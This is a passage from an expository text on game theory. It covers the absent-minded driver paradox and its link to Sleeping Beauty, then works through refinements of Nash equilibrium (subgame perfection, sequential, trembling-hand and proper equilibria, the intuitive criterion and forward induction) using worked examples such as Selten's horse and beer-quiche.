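Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must treat the choice at the other exit as fixed. Leaving now gives 4 if this is the second exit, which has probability 0.4, so it averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives 1 if this is the second exit. If this is the first, the driver will leave at the next exit with probability 1/3, so continuing gives an average of 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Over both cases, continuing averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Both moves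 are equally good, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein described this approach in their original paper and proved that the best initial plan always passes its test. But in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they questioned whether it was the only correct approach. The driver will face identical circumstances at the other exit, so a change of mind now is evidence of a change of mind there too.

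The approach also yields no strategy if the driver has no coin. A driver who plans always to continue believes he is equally likely to be at either exit, and would average 2 by leaving. A driver who plans always to leave must be at the first exit, and would do better to continue. Neither pure strategy passes the test, even though continuing is clearly the better plan at the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the paradox was strongest in this version.

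In a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver needs a new calculation. The driver could remember the plan from the bar, or work it out again, and follow it. This gives the right result with or without a coin, but it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, which many people feel should matter.

Others dispute that probability. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, connects the dispute to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether someone is woken once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think the sleeper, on waking, should assign a probability of 1/3 to being woken only once, because such cases account for a third of all wakings in the long run, while "halfers" keep the probability at 1/2. Schwarz argues that the driver's paradox arises only for thirders. If seeing an exit leaves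 the probabilities of the three destinations unchanged, each plan has the same expected payoff on the road as it had in the bar, and 2/3 remains best.

Piccione and Rubinstein point out that someone who holds the halfer view can lose money on average. Suppose that at every waking someone offers the sleeper a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one waking and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer accepts each time. Half the time the halfer wins $1.10, and half the time they lose $2, for an average loss of 45 cents.

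Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject the premise that the driver learns nothing. The driver might have left the highway before a second exit could come into view, and seeing an exit rules this out. In one of their models, updating on this information makes the best probability of continuing about 0.53. A commenter on Wei Dai's post had derived the same number but rejected it, because the calculation counts the payoff from a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives it only once. This objection is strong if the driver cares about the average payoff per trip.

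| Probability of continuing | Reasoning behind it | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan at the bar; also passes Aumann and colleagues' test | 1.33 |
| 0.53 | Milano and Perea's updating | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | The only plan the driver would not revise for both exits | 1.19 |
| 1 | Best plan without a coin | 1.00 |

Piccione and Rubinstein agree that a driver who can make a binding commitment at the bar should choose 2/3. Milano and Perea are less sure, because in their account the driver would regret that commitment after seeing an exit.

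## What replaces backward induction as a test of rational play?

Nash equilibrium applies to every finite game, with or without hidden moves, but it is a weak test of rational play. It compares whole plans by their average payoffs, and an instruction for a situation that never comes up has no effect on the average. A player can therefore plan something foolish in that situation and still pass. Game theorists say that an information set is off the equilibrium path if play never reaches it when everyone follows the equilibrium.

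Sometimes the foolish instruction is a threat. Magazinnik gives the example of a colony that can rebel or accept colonial rule. If it accepts, the ruling country can keep taxing it, which gives the colony −2 and the country 6, or drop the taxes, which gives the colony 0 and the country 4. If it rebels, the country can grant independence, which gives the colony 3 and the country 0, or go to war. The colony wins a war with probability p, so on average war gives the colony 6p − 8 and the country −6p.

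In one Nash equilibrium, the country plans to answer any rebellion with war, and the colony accepts the taxes because a payoff of −2 is better than the 6p − 8 it would expect from war. But the threat is not credible, because a country facing an actual rebellion would get −6p from war and 0 from letting the colony go, so it would let the colony go. Backward induction removes the threat, and the colony rebels and becomes independent.

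A threat doesn't have to be certain to work. In Selten's two-move game, Slantchev finds a range of equilibria in which player 1 ends the game at once because player 2 threatens the worthless outcome with a probability of at least 1/3. With that threat, continuing would give player 1 an average of no more than 2.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an empty threat can't change the average result, because all equilibria have the same value. But an equilibrium can still include a bad plan for a situation that equilibrium play never reaches. In the convoy game, the commander sails south, and the captain would strike at once if the convoy went north. The commander's plan for being shadowed in the north therefore doesn't affect the result. A plan to scatter there can be part of a Nash equilibrium, although running would save five ships instead of three. The bad plan would lose ships only if the commander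 and the captain both made a mistake.

### Testing every subgame

Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame starts at a single known history and includes everything that follows. If it contains one history from an information set, it must contain all of them. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, Selten argued that once play reaches a subgame, the rest of the tree no longer matters to the players' decisions.

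With perfect information, every history starts a subgame and the test gives the same answers as backward induction. The test also works in some games with hidden moves. Suppose two people play the two-harbour game twice. After the first round, both learn where the ship was and where the shell landed, and the hider then chooses a harbour again. Each of the first round's four possible results is a known history, so it starts a subgame. Each subgame is one round of the original game and is worth 2/3 to the shooter, so we can add 2/3 to the shooter's first-round scores.

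| Shooter's total | Ship in A | Ship in B |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at A | 1 + 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fire at B | 2/3 | 2 + 2/3 |

Adding the same amount to every entry does not change either player's optimal probabilities. Both players choose A with probability 2/3 in each round, and the total value of the two rounds is 4/3.

The odds do change if the second round takes place only after a miss. A miss is then worth 2/3, while a hit is worth 1 in A or 2 in B with nothing to follow. If the hider picks A with probability p, the two shots are equally good when

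p + (1 − p) × 2/3 = p × 2/3 + 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 4/5 and a value of 14/15. The hider now prefers A more strongly, because a hit in B costs 4/3 more than a miss and a hit in A only 1/3 more.

This is still backward induction, but over whole rounds instead of single decisions. We have to solve each round for both players together, but we can still start with the last round and work back to the first. The same procedure shows that every finite game has a subgame perfect equilibrium, because Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium at each step.

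Outside zero-sum games, a subgame may have several equilibria with different payoffs. In another of Magazinnik's examples, player 1 can stay home with a book, which gives both players 2, or go to a concert. If player 1 goes out, each player chooses Bach or Stravinsky without seeing the other's choice. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing.

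The concert subgame has three equilibria: both players choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or both mix, for an average payoff of 3/4 each. Player 1 should go out only if both would then choose Bach. Subgame perfection therefore allows player 1 to go out or to stay at home. But it rules out the equilibrium in which player 1 stays at home but would have chosen Bach, and player 2 Stravinsky, because those choices are not an equilibrium of the subgame.

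### The chain-store paradox

Selten later found a game in which the subgame perfect solution is hard to accept as practical advice. A chain store has branches in, say, ten towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 3. If the rival enters, the chain can either accept this or start a price war. Accepting gives the rival 3 and the chain 1, while a price war gives both 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

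In the tenth town, the chain has no future rivals to deter, so it would accept the new shop, and the rival enters. A price war in the ninth town therefore deters nobody, so the chain accepts entry there too, and the same argument applies back to the first town. The chain earns 10 in total, but it would earn 24 if price wars in the first two towns kept the other eight rivals away. Selten thought that even people who accept the logic would rather fight early on.

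Under backward induction, a rival who has watched nine price wars still expects the chain to give way in the tenth town. Van Damme describes models from 1982, by Kreps and Wilson and by Milgrom and Roberts, that include a tiny probability that the chain actually prefers to fight. In these models, while many towns remain, the chain always acts as if it preferred to fight, and rivals stay out. The chain's preference works like one of Harsanyi's types, a chance move that the rivals can't see. Each rival therefore moves at an information set with more than one history, so the game from that town onwards is no longer a subgame.

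### A threat that no subgame exposes

An entrant can stay out of a market or enter it in one of two ways, L or R. If it enters, the incumbent sees the entry but can't tell which way the entrant chose, and either fights or accommodates. The table gives the entrant's payoff first.

| Entrant | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| L | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| R | −1, −1 | 2, 1 |

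The game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies, "L, accommodate" and "out, fight". In the second, the entrant stays out because it would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do. The threat to fight is empty, because once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets −1 by fighting and at least 0 by accommodating.

Subgame perfection doesn't rule this out. The histories L and R share an information set, so neither starts a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

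The result changes if we redraw the tree so that the entrant first decides whether to enter and then how. The entrant's options and the incumbent's information stay the same, but a subgame now starts after the decision to enter. Accommodating is always better for the incumbent in that subgame, so the entrant chooses L, and "out, fight" fails. Van Damme makes the same point with a similar pair of games, whose differences he considers inessential.

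Redrawing the tree doesn't help when chance makes the hidden move. In an example of Slantchev's, player 1 receives either a game theory book or a *Star Trek* manual, wraps it, and decides whether to offer it to player 2. If player 1 offers it, player 1 gets 1 if player 2 accepts and −1 if player 2 refuses. Player 2 gets 1 for accepting the game theory book and 0 for refusing it, or 0 for accepting the manual and −1 for refusing it. "Never offer, always refuse" is a Nash equilibrium, although player 2 does better by accepting whichever book is in the parcel. Player 1 sees the book before deciding, so we can't move the decision ahead of the chance move, and no subgame starts with the offer.

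Selten originally called subgame perfect equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called this use of the word "premature", renamed the old concept "subgame perfect", and proposed a stricter one based on small mistakes, now called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

### Strategies together with beliefs

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes beliefs part of the equilibrium, so that one can test whether every choice is rational, even at information sets that play never reaches. The economist Bonanno calls sequential equilibrium the most widely used solution concept for extensive games in economics and applied game theory.

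The definition starts with an assessment, which consists of a behaviour strategy for each player and a belief for each information set. Let μ(h) be the believed probability of a history h in the information set I, P(h) the probability that play reaches h under the given strategies, and P(I) the sum of P(h) over all the histories in I. If P(I) is positive, the belief follows from Bayes' rule, as it did for the shooter facing a fixed opponent:

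μ(h) = P(h) / P(I).

Slantchev's lectures include a card game, due to Roger Myerson, in which this calculation explains bluffing. Player 1 draws a red or a black card with equal probability, looks at it, and either folds or raises. Folding wins 1 with a red card and loses 1 with a black one. If player 1 raises, player 2, who hasn't seen the card, can pass and lose 1 to player 1, or meet the raise. If player 2 meets the raise, player 1 wins 2 with a red card and loses 2 with a black one.

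In equilibrium, player 1 always raises with red and bluffs with black one time in three, so player 1 raises with a red card in 1/2 of all games and with a black card in 1/6. After a raise, player 2 should believe that the card is red with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. Meeting the raise gives player 2 an average of −2 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = −1, the same as passing. Player 2 meets the raise two times in three, so bluffing gives player 1 an average of −2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = −1, the same as folding.

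Given the beliefs, we can test the choices. Let U(b | h) be a player's average payoff if play continues from history h and everyone follows the strategies b. The player's average payoff at an information set I is

U(b, μ | I) = the sum of μ(h) × U(b | h) over all histories h in I.

An assessment is sequentially rational if no player, at any of their information sets, could raise this average by changing their own strategy while the others kept theirs. Nash equilibrium requires this only before the game starts. If every information set is on the equilibrium path, as in the card game, a Nash equilibrium with beliefs from Bayes' rule is automatically sequentially rational, because a player with a better choice at one of those sets could have planned it from the beginning.

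Off the equilibrium path, P(I) is zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. Kreps and Wilson's second requirement, consistency, deals with this case. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every available move a positive probability. Play then reaches every information set with positive probability, so Bayes' rule can always be applied. An assessment (b, μ) is consistent if there is a sequence of fully mixed strategies that approaches b, and the beliefs calculated from them by Bayes' rule approach μ. One can think of the extra moves as increasingly rare mistakes.

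A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both sequentially rational and consistent. Only the limit has to be sequentially rational, not the strategies b¹, b², … that converge to it. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, by contrast, the players' choices must also be optimal while mistakes are still possible.

In a game of perfect information, every information set contains one history, so the player must assign it a belief of 1. Consistency then holds automatically, and sequential rationality requires the best choice at every history, which is what backward induction finds. The single-move lemma that Apt and Simon used for perfect information has a counterpart for imperfect information. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (Cao and Dang, 2025) proves that a consistent assessment is a sequential equilibrium if no player can gain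 by changing their choice at a single information set, so one doesn't have to compare whole strategies. Finding a suitable sequence of fully mixed strategies to show consistency can be much harder, and the definition doesn't include a method for finding one.

Every finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson derived this from Selten's theorem that such games have a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and Cao and Dang proved it directly. Every sequential equilibrium is also subgame perfect, so the new test rules out every equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out.

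The guarantee can fail if players choose from a continuous range. In an example of van Damme's, player 1 learns a number t, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and then picks x between 0 and 2. Player 2 sees x but not t, and picks y between 0 and 2. Player 1 gets (x − t)(y − t) and player 2 gets (1 − x)y. Player 2 therefore picks y = 2 if x is below 1 and y = 0 if x is above 1. If x is exactly 1, every y gives player 2 the same payoff.

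If t is 0, player 1 gets 2x for any x below 1, so player 1 wants x as close to 1 as possible and has a best choice only if player 2 answers x = 1 with y = 2. If t is 2, player 1 wants to approach 1 from above and has a best choice only if player 2 answers x = 1 with y = 0. Player 2 can't do both without knowing t, so the game has no sequential equilibrium.

### The entry game and Selten's horse

In the entry game, suppose the incumbent believes that the entrant chose L with probability m. Fighting gives the incumbent −1, and accommodating gives an average of 0 × m + 1 × (1 − m) = 1 − m. Since 1 − m is never below 0, accommodating is better than fighting for every value of m. An entrant who expects the incumbent to accommodate chooses L, which gives 3, compared with 2 for R and 0 for staying out. Bayes' rule then gives m = 1. The only sequential equilibrium is "L, accommodate" with this belief.

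To check consistency, let the entrant stay out with probability ε, choose R with probability ε, and choose L otherwise. After entry, the incumbent assigns L probability (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0.

Selten's 1975 paper includes a more difficult three-player game, known as Selten's horse because of the shape of its tree. Player 1 moves across or down. If player 1 moves across, player 2 also moves across or down. If both move across, the game ends and each player gets 1. If either moves down, player 3 chooses left or right without knowing which of them did. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are as follows.

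| Who moved down | Player 3 chooses left | Player 3 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Player 2 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 moves down, player 3 chooses left, and player 2 would have moved across. Player 1 gets 3 and would get only 1 by moving across. In another equilibrium, players 1 and 2 both move across, and player 3 would have chosen right. Player 1 or player 2 would get nothing by moving down instead.

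Both equilibria are subgame perfect because the game has no smaller subgame. Player 2 knows all the earlier moves, but a subgame can't start at player 2's decision because it would split player 3's information set. Player 3 can't tell whether player 1 or player 2 moved down.

Sequential rationality eliminates the first equilibrium. If player 2 had to move, player 2 would know that player 1 had moved across. Since player 3's strategy is to choose left, player 2 would get 4 by moving down and only 1 by moving across. Player 2's plan to move across is therefore a mistake, but Nash's test doesn't rule it out because player 2 never gets to move in this equilibrium.

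The second equilibrium survives with a suitable belief. Suppose player 3 has to move and believes that player 1 was the one who moved down with probability m. Left gives player 3 an average of 2m and right gives 1 − m, so right is best if m is at most 1/3. Let player 1 move down by mistake with probability ε and player 2 with probability 3ε. The belief is then

m = ε / (ε + (1 − ε) × 3ε) = 1 / (4 − 3ε),

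which approaches 1/4 as the mistakes disappear. The assessment is therefore consistent, and player 3 is right to choose right.

McDonald and Wagner test an algorithm on the horse in *Using Simulated Annealing to Calculate the Trembles of Trembling Hand Perfection*. They add errors to each player's payoffs and conclude that "across, across, right" remains as the errors approach zero. But their formula for player 3 supports this only if player 2's mistakes are at least about twice as likely as player 1's. If both mistakes were equally likely, m would approach 1/2 and player 3 would prefer left, which would tempt player 2 to move down. The equilibrium still passes Kreps and Wilson's test, because the test requires only one suitable sequence of mistakes.

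### One miss and three different beliefs

Beliefs also matter on the equilibrium path, where Bayes' rule determines them completely. Suppose the shooter on Anstee's board of two rows and three columns has two shots and misses with the first, at cell 1 in the top left corner. The miss rules out two of the seven placements, 1-2 and 1-4, so the shooter's information set contains the other five, whatever strategy the hider used.

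The probabilities of those five placements do depend on the hider's strategy. If all seven were equally likely at first, each had probability 1/7 and the chance of a miss was 5/7, so each remaining placement now has probability (1/7)/(5/7) = 1/5. Three of them cover cell 5 (4-5, 5-6 and 2-5), so that cell holds part of the ship with probability 3/5. If the hider instead chose equally among the three columns, only the middle and right columns remain, with probability 1/2 each. The table also includes a hider who chooses the right column half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

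| Cell | All seven placements equally likely | Three columns equally likely | Right column favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The best shot after the same miss therefore depends on the hider. Against the first hider, the shooter should fire at cell 5. Against the second, cells 2, 3, 5 and 6 are equally good. Against the third, the shooter should fire at cell 3 or 6, because a shot at cell 5 would hit only a third of the time. A shot at cell 4 could hit the first hider's ship, but not the second's or third's.

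If the shooter scores 1 for hitting the ship with either shot, it is optimal for the hider to choose each of the three columns with equal probability. Two shots can cover at most two columns, so the shooter hits with probability at most 2/3. The shooter can guarantee 2/3 by firing at two of the cells 1, 3 and 5, chosen at random and in random order, because every placement covers exactly one of them. Under this strategy, a shooter who misses at cell 1 fires next at 3 or 5 with equal probability.

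As in the two-harbour game, the right belief alone doesn't determine how to shoot. Always firing at cell 5 would also be consistent with that belief, but a ship in the right column would then be safe whenever the first shot went to cell 1, and the shooter's overall chance of hitting it would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

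## What should a player believe after an unexpected move?

On Anstee's board, cells 1, 2 and 3 form the top row and cells 4, 5 and 6 the bottom row, and the hider places a two-cell ship. Suppose the shooter now has five shots, and if they hit both cells of the ship, the shooter wins a point and the hider loses one. The hider also loses 3 points for placing the ship horizontally, which is more than that placement could ever save, so the hider places it vertically. The shooter fires along the top row until a shot hits and then fires at the cell below, which always wins against a vertical ship.

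Then, in one game, the shots at 1, 2 and 3 all miss. The shooter had given this a probability of zero. Only two placements remain, 4-5 and 5-6, and both include cell 5, so the fourth shot, at 5, is certain to hit. The last shot has to go to 4 or 6, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine the odds between them.

The shooter can form a belief by assuming that the hider sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the hider mistakenly chooses 4-5 with small probability ε and 5-6 with probability kε. After the three misses, the shooter assigns 4-5 probability ε/(ε + kε) = 1/(1 + k), however small ε is.

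| Mistake 5-6, compared with 4-5 | Belief in 4-5 | Best last shot |
|---|---|---|
| A third as likely | 3/4 | 4 |
| Equally likely | 1/2 | 4 or 6 |
| Three times as likely | 1/4 | 6 |

If 5-6 has probability ε² instead, the belief in 4-5 approaches 1 as ε shrinks. We can therefore justify any belief from 0 to 1, and so either shot, by choosing a suitable pattern of mistakes.

### How much to demand of a belief

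Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the least demanding test. *Lecture 2* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines it as a set of strategies and beliefs in which every choice is best given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever play arrives with positive probability. At points that play would never reach under those strategies, the player may believe anything.

This allows some strange changes of mind. After the three misses, the shooter may be certain that the ship is on 4-5, then after the hit at 5 be certain that it is on 5-6, even though a shot at 5 would hit in either case. Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition rules this out, because under any fully mixed strategy the hit does not change the odds between the two placements.

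Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium can also allow a bad equilibrium. In one version of the entry game, the entrant first decides whether to enter, then chooses L or R without the incumbent seeing which. Suppose the payoffs for one outcome change, so that when the incumbent fights an entrant who chose R, the incumbent now gets 2 and the entrant gets −2.

| Entrant | Incumbent fights | Incumbent accommodates |
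|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| L | −1, −1 | 3, 0 |
| R | −2, 2 | 2, 1 |

Once in the market, the entrant does better with L whatever the incumbent does. Suppose the entrant stays out and plans to choose L if it ever enters, while the incumbent plans to fight because it would believe that the entrant had chosen R. This is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium because entry has probability zero, so the incumbent may believe anything after it. But it isn't subgame perfect, because fighting is a bad reply to L. Consistency requires the probability the incumbent assigns to L to approach 1 as the entrant's mistakes disappear, so the incumbent accommodates and the entrant enters.

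Economists use several versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that are stricter than the weak version but less strict than sequential equilibrium. Wolitzky advises anyone applying the concept to say which version they mean.

Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) is stricter than sequential equilibrium. Both start from a sequence of fully mixed strategies that approaches the equilibrium, but trembling-hand perfection requires each player's choice at each information set to be a best reply to every member of the sequence, not only in the limit. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees*, give a game that separates the two. Player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 0 or let player 2 decide whether to give player 1 a point. Player 2 would not give the point, so player 1 gets 0 either way, and ending the game is part of a sequential equilibrium.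 But if player 2 gives the point by mistake with probability ε, letting player 2 decide is worth ε to player 1 and ending the game is still worth 0, so ending it is not trembling-hand perfect.

The shooter would not have had to guess if they had been similarly cautious. After misses at 1 and 2, a vertical ship must be on 3-6, and shots at 3 and 6 are equally good against it. But a third shot at 6 leaves enough shots to sink the ship in any placement still possible, whether that shot hits or misses.

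Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is weak perfect Bayesian. For almost all payoffs, Selten's trembling-hand perfection and Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium allow the same outcomes, because they differ only when payoffs tie. These results assume that players make mistakes separately at each information set. If players instead make mistakes when choosing whole plans, a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium may not even be subgame perfect.

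### A gift on Christmas morning

None of these tests establishes which mistakes are more likely. Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate the problem with a game in which Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Before she guesses, Bob may give her a second penny. Giving it away can only hurt him, so in equilibrium he never does. If he does anyway, Alice can't use Bayes' rule to work out the odds of heads or tails.

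In one sequential equilibrium, Alice always guesses heads after Bob gives her a gift. If Bob had hidden the penny tails up, she would end up with only the gift of one penny. Guessing at random would have guaranteed her an average of one and a half pennies.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds the requirement that a mistake that loses more must be far less likely than one that loses less. Alice therefore treats a gift as a slip by someone who otherwise plays well. If she guesses heads after a gift, Bob loses two pennies by giving one when the hidden penny is heads up, but only one when it is tails up. The smaller mistake is far more likely, so Alice should believe that the penny is tails up and guess tails. In the same way, if she favors either side, she should believe that the other side is up, so the only consistent strategy is to guess heads and tails with equal probability.

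Requiring a proper equilibrium has odd results in games of perfect information, where it can make players randomise between moves that have equal value under backward induction. The opponent is assumed to try to avoid mistakes, so a player shouldn't always set the same trap. Miltersen and Sørensen calculate that in a proper equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, the first player opens in the middle square with probability 1/13.

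### Beer or quiche

When a player has private information, an unexpected move may be an attempt to reveal it. Cho and Kreps (1987) study signalling games in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. In these games, a sender who knows their own type chooses a message, and a receiver who sees only the message replies. In their best-known example, nine senders in ten are strong and the rest are weak. The sender chooses beer or quiche for breakfast, and the receiver sees the choice and decides whether to start a duel.

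Strong senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. The sender gets 1 point for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver gets 1 point for duelling with a weak sender or for leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the sender's payoff first.

| Sender and breakfast | Duel | No duel |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strong, quiche | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
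| Weak, beer | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Weak, quiche | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, both types of sender drink beer. The receiver learns nothing from the beer, so he still believes that the sender is strong with probability 9/10 and doesn't duel. If the sender had quiche instead, the receiver would duel.

In another equilibrium, both types eat quiche and the receiver duels only after beer. Strong senders get 2, and would get 1 by ordering beer. Weak senders get 3, and would get 0. Duelling after beer makes sense if the receiver believes that a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2. To justify such a belief, let weak senders order beer by mistake with probability ε and strong ones with probability ε². The belief that a beer drinker is weak is then

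0.1ε / (0.1ε + 0.9ε²) = 1 / (1 + 9ε),

which approaches 1. The equilibrium is therefore sequential. It is also trembling-hand perfect, because every player strictly prefers their choice and small enough mistakes don't change that. Yet the belief is odd. Weak senders have to order beer by mistake at least nine times as often as strong ones, although they are the ones who dislike it.

Cho and Kreps reject the quiche equilibrium with their intuitive criterion. A weak sender gets 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 from beer, even with no duel. A strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. Only a strong sender could gain from beer, so the receiver should conclude that a beer drinker is strong, and not duel. Strong senders then switch to beer, so the equilibrium no longer holds. The beer equilibrium satisfies the criterion because only a weak sender could gain by switching to quiche,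 which makes a duel after quiche reasonable.

Let u*(t) be the equilibrium payoff of type t, and let m be a message that no type sends in equilibrium. The test first rules out every type t for which u*(t) is more than it could get from m under any reply that is best for the receiver given some belief. It then allows only beliefs that give those types probability zero. The equilibrium fails the test if some type t would get more than u*(t) from m under every reply that is best for the receiver given one of the allowed beliefs.

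Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, applies the criterion to Michael Spence's model of education as a signal of ability. Suppose workers produce either 1 or 2, employers pay what they expect a worker to produce, and s years of schooling cost a worker s divided by their productivity. One year is enough to distinguish the better workers, because a weaker worker who took it would raise their wage by 1 at a cost of 1. In another sequential equilibrium, the better workers take 1.5 years because employers would assume that anyone with less is a weaker worker. But a weaker worker would lose by taking 1.2 years, even if paid 2. Employers should therefore infer that anyone with 1.2 years is a better worker and pay them 2. Better workers would then choose 1.2 years over 1.5, so the equilibrium fails. With three or more types of worker, the criterion no longer selects a single equilibrium.

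Stricter tests, such as Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel's "divinity" (1987), can do so. Divinity compares types that could all gain from a surprise message. If type A would gain from it under every reply that tempts type B, and under other replies too, the receiver should not raise the odds of B relative to A.

Economists often explain the intuitive criterion with an imaginary speech in which the beer drinker points out that a weak sender would have had no reason to order beer. The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that if players can make speeches, the model of the game should include those speeches and the conclusions players draw from them.

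Later work defends the result without relying on a speech. Wolitzky describes a 2021 model by Tommaso Denti in which the receiver has to pay to observe the breakfast. If everyone ate quiche, the receiver would not pay to look, and so couldn't carry out a threat to duel only with beer drinkers. In every equilibrium of this model, strong senders drink beer. As the cost of looking falls to zero and the receiver does look, weak senders almost always drink beer too. In other models, players learn from experience. Senders try every message at some point, so receivers find out who sends the unusual ones.

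### What a rejected alternative reveals

An unexpected move can also reveal what a player plans to do next. In Magazinnik's concert example, player 1 gets 2 by staying at home. If player 1 goes out, player 1 gets 3 if both players choose Bach, 1 if both choose Stravinsky and 0 if they choose differently. Subgame perfection allows player 1 to stay at home because both would choose Stravinsky if player 1 went out.

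But a player 1 who goes out has given up a sure 2, and could get at most 1 from Stravinsky. Player 2 should therefore conclude that player 1 is going to Bach, and go there too. Player 1 can count on this, so goes out and gets 3. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. Backward induction assumes that a player who has made an odd move will still choose well from then on, while forward induction also looks for a sensible reason for the move.

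This reasoning can have surprising consequences. In an example from Elchanan Ben-Porath and Eddie Dekel (1992), player 1 can publicly burn 2.5 points before the two players move simultaneously.

| Player 1 | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 9, 6 | 0, 4 |
| D | 4, 0 | 6, 9 |

Burning points and then choosing D yields at most 3.5, while D without burning yields at least 4. If player 1 burns points, player 2 should therefore expect U and choose L, which leaves player 1 with 6.5. D without burning yields at most 6, which is less than 6.5, so a player 1 who keeps the points must also be planning U. Player 2 then chooses L, and player 1 gets 9. The argument removes inferior plans one after another, and Wolitzky warns that the result can depend on the order of removal.

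Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that a solution should survive inessential changes to the tree. Suppose that in the concert game, a player 1 who doesn't stay at home at first can roll a die instead of choosing Bach or Stravinsky. On a one to four, player 1 stays at home after all, and on a five or six, player 1 goes to Bach. This change is inessential, since anybody can roll a die before deciding. The die yields 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 7/3 on average if player 2 would choose Bach, and 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 if player 2 would choose Stravinsky. Both are more than Stravinsky can yield, so a rational player 1 never chooses Stravinsky after passing up the first chance to stay at home. In any sequential equilibrium of the new tree, player 2 must therefore expect Bach, and player 1 goes out.

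Here, applying ordinary backward induction after a harmless change to the tree gives the same answer as forward induction. *On Forward Induction* proves a general theorem of this kind for two-player games with perfect recall, using a version of backward induction somewhat stricter than sequential equilibrium.

Kohlberg and Mertens's own solution is a set of equilibria. A set is stable if every game formed by forcing small mistakes on the players has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller set within it has this property. They used sets because in some games no single equilibrium survives every pattern of small mistakes.

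### Was it a slip?

A solution built to capture forward induction can violate backward induction, because a stable set may contain no sequential equilibrium. In 1990, John Hillas proposed a definition of stability that avoids this problem.

Manea (2016), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, asks whether the changes to the tree are inessential. If the entrant in the entry game chooses among out, L and R in one step, a mistake can lead to L or R with any odds. If the entrant first decides whether to enter, one that enters by mistake can still choose carefully between L and R. Someone who thinks of surprises as mistakes therefore has a reason to treat the two trees differently.

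Another objection is that sequential equilibrium derives beliefs by assuming that mistakes at different information sets are independent. Suppose a hider places one ship on each of two boards, with the 3-point charge for each horizontal ship, and the shooter finds that the first is horizontal. Consistency requires the shooter to remain practically certain that the second is vertical, but a hider who misunderstood the charge would probably have placed both horizontally.

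Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) argue in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that a player's beliefs about what others will do can be linked even when the others choose independently. In their example, two strangers do best by making the same choice, either an ambitious one or a cautious one, and a third player bets on what they will do. Suppose the third player thinks it equally likely that people in this position are all ambitious or all cautious. The chance that the second stranger is ambitious is then 1/2, but it rises to 1 if the third player learns that the first made the ambitious choice. It rises because the third player has learned how people approach such games, not because the strangers have influenced each other.

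The most basic objection to treating a surprise as a slip is that it may show the opponent isn't rational or wants something unexpected. After nine price wars, a rival in Selten's chain-store game has little reason to treat each war as a separate slip. Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine (1988) replaced slips with a small uncertainty about the players' preferences. Under this approach, a player who surprises once may do so again, and the resulting test resembles trembling-hand perfection applied to whole plans. Sequential equilibrium is stricter, and Wolitzky concludes that it implicitly treats early surprises as random slips.

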